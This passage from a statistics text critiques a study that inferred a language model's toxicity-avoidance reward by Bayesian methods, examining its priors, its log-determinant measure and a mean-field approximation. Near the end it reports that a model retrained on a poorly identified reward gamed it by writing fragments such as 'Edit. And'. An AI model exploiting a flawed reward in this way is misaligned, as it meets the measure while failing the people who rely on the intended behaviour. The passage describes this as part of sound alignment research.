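In theory, the last column should not depend on the conditional prior. To compute it, Norets and Shimizu take all posterior draws whose choice probabilities fall in a 95 per cent credible set, and report the lowest and highest number of visits among them. They warn that these intervals might be too wide. The intervals can also be too narrow, because a sampler seldom reaches combinations that the prior makes very improbable. In a second simulation, where the shocks did follow the extreme value distribution,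 the length of this interval for free visits ranged from 1.00 to 2.56 depending on the prior.

### A shrinking posterior for language models

Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *The Alignment Auditor*, apply Bayesian reward inference to language models. They trained several models of 70 million to 8 billion parameters to avoid toxic language, using a toxicity classifier's score as the reward, which gave them a true reward to compare with the inferred one. For each prompt, they paired a continuation from the trained model with one from the original model. Their likelihood treats each pair as a noisy comparison that the trained model's text won, with a probability that depends on the difference in reward. The reward is a weighted sum of fixed features of the text, and the weights have independent normal priors with mean zero and equal variances.

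Bou and colleagues divide the pairs into five rounds and use the posterior from each round as the prior for the next. They measure ambiguity by the log-determinant of the posterior's covariance matrix, which falls as the volume of the posterior shrinks. For a model with a billion parameters, the log-determinant was −196 with one round and −897 with five. They say the sequential updates "effectively eliminate non-identifiability".

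But the identified set did not shrink, because all five rounds contain the same kind of pairs, from the same two models and the same collection of prompts. Bou and colleagues treat each continuation as a single step, so no later rewards offset the immediate one, and the ambiguity is smaller than in the mouse's case. Some remains if, for example, insults and capital letters always appear together in the same proportion. The pairs then inform only the sum of their weights, as in the sum example. If every feature varies separately, the model identifies all the weights from the start, and more rounds only reduce sampling error.

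The log-determinant does not distinguish these cases. Emma's prior in the sum example has the same form as the one Bou and colleagues use, with a variance of 2.5 for both x and y. The table shows her exact posterior and their kind of approximation, which treats the unknowns as independent.

| Observations | Variance of x: exact | Variance of x: approximate | Log-determinant: exact | Log-determinant: approximate |
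|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 2.5 | 2.5 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| 100 | 1.25 | 0.010 | −4.4 | −9.2 |
| 10,000 | 1.25 | 0.0001 | −9.0 | −18.4 |

Even the exact log-determinant falls without limit because the sum becomes more certain, while the variance of x stays at 1.25. The approximation is worse because the exact posterior is a long, thin ridge, and the best-fitting distribution with x and y independent is a small blob on it, so x appears to be known precisely. The precision per observation that Koop, Pesaran and Smith propose would be equally misleading if a researcher computed it from this approximation.

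The comparison between one round and five is also problematic because exact Bayesian updating gives the same posterior whether the data arrive together or in batches. If the single-round analysis used all the pairs, the difference between −196 and −897 must come from the approximation or from the way the researchers fitted it. If it used only a fifth of them, the difference may just reflect the larger sample in the five-round analysis. Accuracy in predicting which text came from the trained model was about the same, at 76.0 per cent with one round and 75.2 per cent with five.

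Bou and colleagues report results for only one prior and leave others, such as priors for learning which features matter, to future work. In the example of insults and capital letters, their prior would divide the credit equally between the two features. A prior under which few features are likely to matter would favour giving all the credit to one. Either division could fit the pairs equally well, but the two would give different rewards to a polite message written in capitals.

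Bou and colleagues also found a correlation of 0.989 between the uncertainty about a text's reward and the text's distance from the training data, which they take as confirmation that the method detects unfamiliar inputs. But much of the correlation would probably exist without any demonstrations, because under the prior alone, the variance of a text's reward is proportional to the sum of its squared features. The researchers standardised the features, so this sum is large for any text far from the average. The variance can still be a useful warning. It was much better than a toxicity score at detecting texts into which the researchers had inserted irrelevant keywords.

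The most informative check was to train the original model again with the inferred reward. A model trained this way can produce texts unlike any in the pairs, and so exploit features whose weights the pairs left undetermined. With the reward from the first round, it learned to avoid toxic words by writing fragments such as "Edit. And". With the rewards from later rounds, it wrote coherent text, and its toxicity fell about as much as with the true reward. The extra pairs clearly improved the estimate, and any remaining ambiguity did little harm in this task. Repeating the training with a reward that predicts the pairs equally well but was inferred under a different prior would show whether this result was due to the data or to the prior.
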